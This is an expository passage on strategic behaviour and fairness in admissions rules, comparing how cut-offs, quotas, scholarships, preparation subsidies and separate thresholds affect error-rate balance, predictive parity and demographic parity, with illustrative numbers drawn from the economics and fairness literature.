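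Those figures take the number of qualified students as given. Suppose instead that students choose whether to prepare, and that a seat is worth $40,000 to them. The cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly between zero and $48,000 (1.2 times the value of a seat) in group A, and between zero and $120,000 (3 times the value) in group B. As before, students prepare if this cost is less than the value of a seat times *T* − *F*, the increase in their chance of admission from qualifying. Under the single cut-off, that product is $24,000, so half of group A and a fifth of group B prepare.

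The stricter test for group B is now self-defeating because it weakens the incentive to qualify. The gain from qualifying drops from 60 percentage points to 37.5, so the base rate falls to 12.5 percent and the qualified share of those admitted falls from 80 percent to 70. The school would then have to tighten the test again.

Equal quotas also have different results once applicants respond. With 41 seats for each group, base rates settle at 44 percent in group A and 17 percent in group B. The quotas keep admission rates equal, but the qualified share of those admitted, which averaged 80 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B when the quotas began, ends at 76 and 34 percent.

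Only effort can change base rates. If applicants merely game the test, the number who are qualified does not change, and the impossibility result applies in full.

### The rule that encourages the most preparation

A school that wants as many qualified applicants as possible has a reason to equalize error rates between groups, even apart from fairness. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* for a court that wants to minimize crime, and the argument carries over to admissions. The school gets the most preparation from each group by maximizing *T* − *F*. The best cut-off is the score that qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to get. That score depends on the test, not on how hard or expensive it is for applicants to prepare, so both groups have the same cut-off and the same error rates.

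A school that only wants to pick the applicants most likely to be qualified can give two groups different incentives to qualify. With the test used to illustrate Coate and Loury's argument, and base rates of 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, the school sets standards at which qualifying raises a student's chances of admission by 50 percentage points in A but only 32 in B. Group B's low base rate helps predict whether a student is qualified, but she can't change it by studying, so using it weakens her reason to study.

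The result requires that people respond to the rule, that the school see scores at the same rate in both groups, and that a score depend only on preparation. Admissions tests may well fail the last condition. Suppose the test passes 90 percent of qualified and 10 percent of unqualified applicants in group A, but 80 and 20 percent in group B. Under the rule that produces the most preparation, preparing then raises an applicant's chance of admission by 80 percentage points in group A and 60 in group B, so neither the error rates nor the incentives are equal. For scores that follow a bell curve or certain similar distributions, Jung and colleagues find that equalizing either one of the error rates deters more crime than equalizing the incentive, and that both deter less than leaving all of them unequal.

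They also argue that error-rate balance is easier for a regulator to check than the usual test for discrimination, which requires finding the borderline case in each group. That advantage is smaller in admissions because, as *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* points out, an institution typically sees how qualified applicants are only after accepting them.

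With balanced error rates, the base rates in the example are still 50 percent for group A and 20 percent for group B, so predictive parity fails. If seats are worth the same to everyone and the test limits group B's gain to 60 points, the school can match the base rates only by discouraging group A. It would have to cut group A's gain to 24 points, so that 20 percent of each group would qualify.

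### Adjusting the stakes

In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty also let the institution change the stakes, meaning what admission is worth to each group. Their method first equalizes error rates across groups, then adjusts the stakes until the groups' behaviour matches.

If the test is more accurate for group A, the first step deliberately adds mistakes to that group's admission decisions. Suppose the pass rates are 90 and 10 percent in group A and 80 and 20 percent in group B. The school could admit seven eighths of the group A applicants who pass and one eighth of those who fail, which would make group A's admission rates 80 and 20 percent too. This discards good information, and Penn and Patty use the method to prove what is possible without recommending it.

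In the main example, the test already works equally well for both groups, so only the stakes need to change. Group B's preparation costs are 2.5 times group A's, so a seat must be worth 2.5 times as much to group B's members, or $100,000. The college could achieve this by giving each student it admits from group B a $60,000 scholarship. The last column of the table shows an alternative outside their method, in which the college pays 60 percent of group B's preparation costs.

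| | Group A | Group B, no help | Group B, scholarship | Group B, preparation subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a seat | $40,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Admission rate | 50% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a seat if qualified | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Qualified share of those admitted | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Average net payoff | $14,000 | $10,400 | $35,000 | $14,000 |
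| Cost to the college per 100 applicants | None | None | $3 million | $900,000 |

The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured costs like these. With the scholarship, error-rate balance, predictive parity and demographic parity all hold. But a college can't use one grant to equalize both behaviour and payoffs here. The scholarship more than closes the gap in net payoff, leaving students in group B with 2.5 times as much as students in group A. A grant of about $10,700 would equalize average net payoffs but raise group B's base rate only to 25 percent.

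The subsidy does both, and it costs less because it goes only to students who prepare, while the scholarship also goes to ten unqualified students who passed by luck. The difficulty with the subsidy, which Coate and Loury raised, is that a college can't easily see how hard students are studying or how difficult they find it.

In the example, the college also has room for everyone who passes, which would now be 100 students. If it has only 82 seats and draws lots among those who pass, base rates settle at 44 percent in both groups and each gets 41 seats. All three definitions still hold together, but group A loses nine seats and prepares less than before.

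### Equal stakes and aligned incentives

Penn and Patty propose two further criteria for judging such a design. *Equal stakes* means that the same decision has the same consequences for everyone. *Aligned incentives* means that no group prepares less under the rule than it would if admission brought no reward. They prove that a school can always achieve error-rate balance, predictive parity and aligned incentives together if it can vary the stakes.

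Whether equal stakes can hold as well depends on how costs are spread. If, at every possible cost, a smaller share of group B than of group A can qualify for that amount or less, the stakes have to differ. (The example has a loophole because its costs have an upper limit. If a seat were worth $200,000 to everyone, everyone in both groups would qualify.)

Sometimes neither group is worse off at every level. In one of the paper's examples, converted here to dollars, preparation costs average zero in group A and $20,000 in group B, with standard deviations of $40,000 and $20,000. A student with a negative cost would do the work for its own sake. Group A has more of these students, but also more who find preparation extremely hard. With the same test and a seat worth $40,000, 73 percent of group A and 58 percent of group B would qualify. If a seat were worth about $67,000 to everyone, 84 percent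 of each group would qualify, and all four fairness criteria would hold.

That solution depends on where the two cost distributions cross. If group B's costs averaged minus $20,000 instead, equal stakes could match the groups only by making admission worse for applicants than rejection, and the share who qualify would fall to 16 percent in both groups. Such a policy would violate aligned incentives, and no college would consider it. The four criteria can therefore hold together in a range of cases, but probably not in those that prompt most corrections, where one group finds preparation harder throughout the distribution.

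### Giving each group different weights

Somerstep and colleagues look for a way to reach equal base rates without unequal stakes. They study employers and judge a hiring rule by the workforce it produces once new workers who trained under it have replaced the old ones.

With a single score, the definitions mostly cannot hold together. If the test is equally accurate for both groups, equal error rates require the same cut-off for both. But when the cost of becoming qualified differs between the groups, that cut-off leaves their base rates, the shares who are qualified, unequal. In a version of Coate and Loury's model where one group has higher costs throughout and costs have no upper limit, the only rules that meet every criterion are those under which nobody becomes qualified.

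An institution that measures many skills has more freedom. Suppose improving any skill takes four times as much effort for group B as for group A. In Somerstep and colleagues' solutions, skills that people can improve then count twice as much for group B as for group A, and traits that nobody can change count half as much. As a result, both groups have the same distribution of skill and the same error rates.

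Their equations imply, although they don't discuss it, that group A puts in twice as much effort as group B, at the same total cost, but improves no more in what the employer needs. Group A's formula has to reward skills in less useful proportions, because otherwise its lower costs would let it improve more than group B. The design therefore equalizes the groups partly by wasting some of group A's work.

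Somerstep and colleagues describe this as achieving reform without unequal treatment, which is true if treatment means error rates and admission rates. But two applicants with identical files can get different scores because they belong to different groups, so a college that isn't allowed to consider group membership couldn't use this approach. The employer also has to know in advance how people will respond, and the theory doesn't cover the years before the population has adjusted.

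### Separate cut-offs when scores mean different things

The case for separate rules is stronger if the same score reflects different levels of preparation in the two groups. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and qualified students score above 30 in group A and above 60 in group B. A seat is worth $40,000, and the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly from zero to about $57,000 in both groups. In the model in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, a school that uses one cut-off for both groups can settle at either 30 or 60. A cut-off of 30 leads 70 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B to become qualified, while a cut-off of 60 leads 40 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B to do so.

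With a cut-off of about 46, 54 percent of each group would qualify, but that balance is unstable. If slightly more students in either group qualified, the school would do better to lower its cut-off to 30. If slightly fewer qualified, it would do better to raise it to 60. Either way, the two groups' rates would diverge.

With separate cut-offs of 30 and 60, the school makes no mistakes and 70 percent of each group qualifies. Every definition holds except group-blindness.

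Real tests make mistakes within each group, which makes the benefit less certain. The same paper simulated lending with American credit scores and invented costs. When costs followed the same uniform distribution in every group, separate rules raised the share of white and Asian borrowers who became able to repay and lowered it for Black and Hispanic borrowers, with all changes under 3 percentage points. With other cost distributions, the effects were large, and their direction depended on how many people in the group were qualified at the start.

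Subsidizing the Black group's investment worked better, as the paper's theory predicts. But very large subsidies stopped helping under separate rules, because lenders and borrowers kept reacting to each other without reaching a stable outcome.

### When a fairness constraint makes results less equal

All these designs target effort. A fairness constraint that ignores gaming can leave groups' admission rates further apart than no constraint would. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) studies schools and agencies that use one cut-off for everyone and choose it partly to narrow the gap between groups.

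Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a share 1 − *s*² of group A and (1 − *s*)² of group B score above *s*. With a cut-off of *s*, the gap in admission rates is 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is widest at 0.5. The most accurate cut-off is 0.6, where the gap is 48 percentage points. The school narrows the gap to 32 points by raising the cut-off to 0.8.

If everyone can add up to 0.3 to their score by gaming, a cut-off of 0.6 admits everyone whose honest score is at least 0.3, and the gap is 42 points. The cut-off of 0.8, which was supposed to be fairer, admits everyone whose honest score is at least 0.5, and the gap is 50 points. Most of the students the higher cut-off was meant to exclude are in group A, and they score close enough to it to get in by gaming.

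If the school had narrowed the gap by lowering the cut-off to 0.2, gaming would have narrowed it further. Estornell and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If higher scores go with being qualified and with belonging to the advantaged group, then over some range of gaming the constraint backfires if and only if it made the rule more selective. The constraint tends to make the rule more selective when the advantaged group is over-represented just above the most accurate cut-off. However, the stricter rule can become the more accurate of the two when people game a lot.

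The tests simulated gaming using three real datasets, which cover law students' bar exam results, crime in communities, and reoffending. With rules based on a single measure, the fairer cut-off was the more selective one in all but one of the cases shown in the paper's main text. With rules that combined several measures, the reversal was common in the law-school and community-crime data but infrequent in the reoffending data.

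The result applies better to eligibility rules with a pass mark, such as a minimum score for entering a lottery, than to competition for a fixed number of seats. In a competition, a school can't raise its cut-off without leaving seats empty, and if everyone gains the same number of points, the same students get in.

### Equal incentives for worthwhile effort

A college cares more about some kinds of effort than others. It might want both groups to have an equal reason to take harder courses but not mind who polishes their essays. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) studies how much accuracy an institution loses when it must keep the difference between the groups' desirable effort within a limit. An outside body, such as a regulator, decides which improvements are desirable. The groups can differ in how hard it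 is for them to change their applications and in what they learn about the rule from their peers.

In a simplified model, a student's weekly hours of coursework equal the weight that coursework gets in the formula, divided by how difficult coursework is for her. With a weight of 10, and difficulty of 1 in group A and 2 in group B, students work 10 and 5 hours. If the groups may differ by no more than 2 hours, the weight has to fall to 4, and they work 4 and 2 hours. This narrows the gap, but everyone studies less, and the formula takes much less account of coursework.

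This helps explain the main result of their experiments on census data, which was that limiting the difference in incentives reduced accuracy most when the groups' existing disadvantages lay in the same features that the outside body wanted people to improve. If group B's only disadvantage were the price of essay consultants, the limit on coursework would not reduce accuracy. Unfortunately, poor applicants are often at a disadvantage compared with rich ones in the things a college most wants applicants to learn.

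Efthymiou and colleagues also consider a one-sided limit, which allows stronger incentives for the disadvantaged group but not weaker ones. Many people would find this limit fairer, but it makes the best rule much harder to compute, so they use an approximation and calculate how much could be lost by doing so.

### Unequal stakes or unequal thresholds

The table shows whether each correction meets demographic parity, error-rate balance and predictive parity. The first six rows use the main example, in which the test is equally accurate for both groups and only costs differ. The results for proxies and optional tests depend on who holds the proxy or has a score to submit, so neither correction guarantees any of the three definitions.

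| Rule | Before applicants respond | After they respond | What differs by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | Error-rate balance | Error-rate balance | Nothing |
| Equal quotas | Demographic parity | Demographic parity | Chance of a seat for the same result |
| Fixed bonus that equalizes admission rates at first | Demographic parity | None (rates of 50% and 48%) | Chance of a seat for the same result |
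| Lottery among everyone | Demographic parity, error-rate balance | All three, but nobody prepares | Nothing |
| Scholarship for admitted students | Error-rate balance | All three | Value of a seat |
| Preparation subsidy | Error-rate balance | All three | Price of preparation |
| Class rank or another proxy | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | Nothing directly |
| Optional test | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | Nothing directly |

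A quota or a bonus gives the groups different cut-offs. These are easy to defend when the test underestimates one group's preparation. If a 30 from one group reflects the same preparation as a 60 from another, equally prepared students need different cut-offs to be treated equally.

Unequal stakes are easier to justify when a score means the same thing in both groups and only the costs differ. A student in group A can object that someone with the same result got more money, but not that someone with a worse result took her seat. If places are limited, she may still lose her seat, but only to a student who passed the same test. Employers also have no reason to discount group B's degrees once graduates of both groups are equally likely to be qualified.

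Penn and Patty point to familiar policies that attach different consequences to the same decision, such as means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. They also cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1971 that a formally neutral rule needs justification if it has unequal effects. Equal stakes are a neutral rule of this kind. They leave open whether unequal stakes are the right remedy, which they think depends on law, institutional goals and moral commitments outside their model.

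The case is weaker because the scholarship in the example is worth more than the seat, which few people would accept as fair to group A. A grant that only equalized net payoffs would be easier to defend, although group B's admitted students would still be less likely to be qualified than group A's (58 percent versus 80 percent). A college or government that can pay for preparation directly avoids the problem, for instance by funding algebra classes instead of trying to measure each student's effort.

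Neither kind of payment does much for a student applying this autumn. She has already paid the higher price for preparation or gone without it, and a scholarship can't make up for four years of missed mathematics. A lower threshold can still get her a seat, which is the best argument for unequal thresholds when the test is sound. But this argument applies only to students who grew up before the cost of preparing changed.
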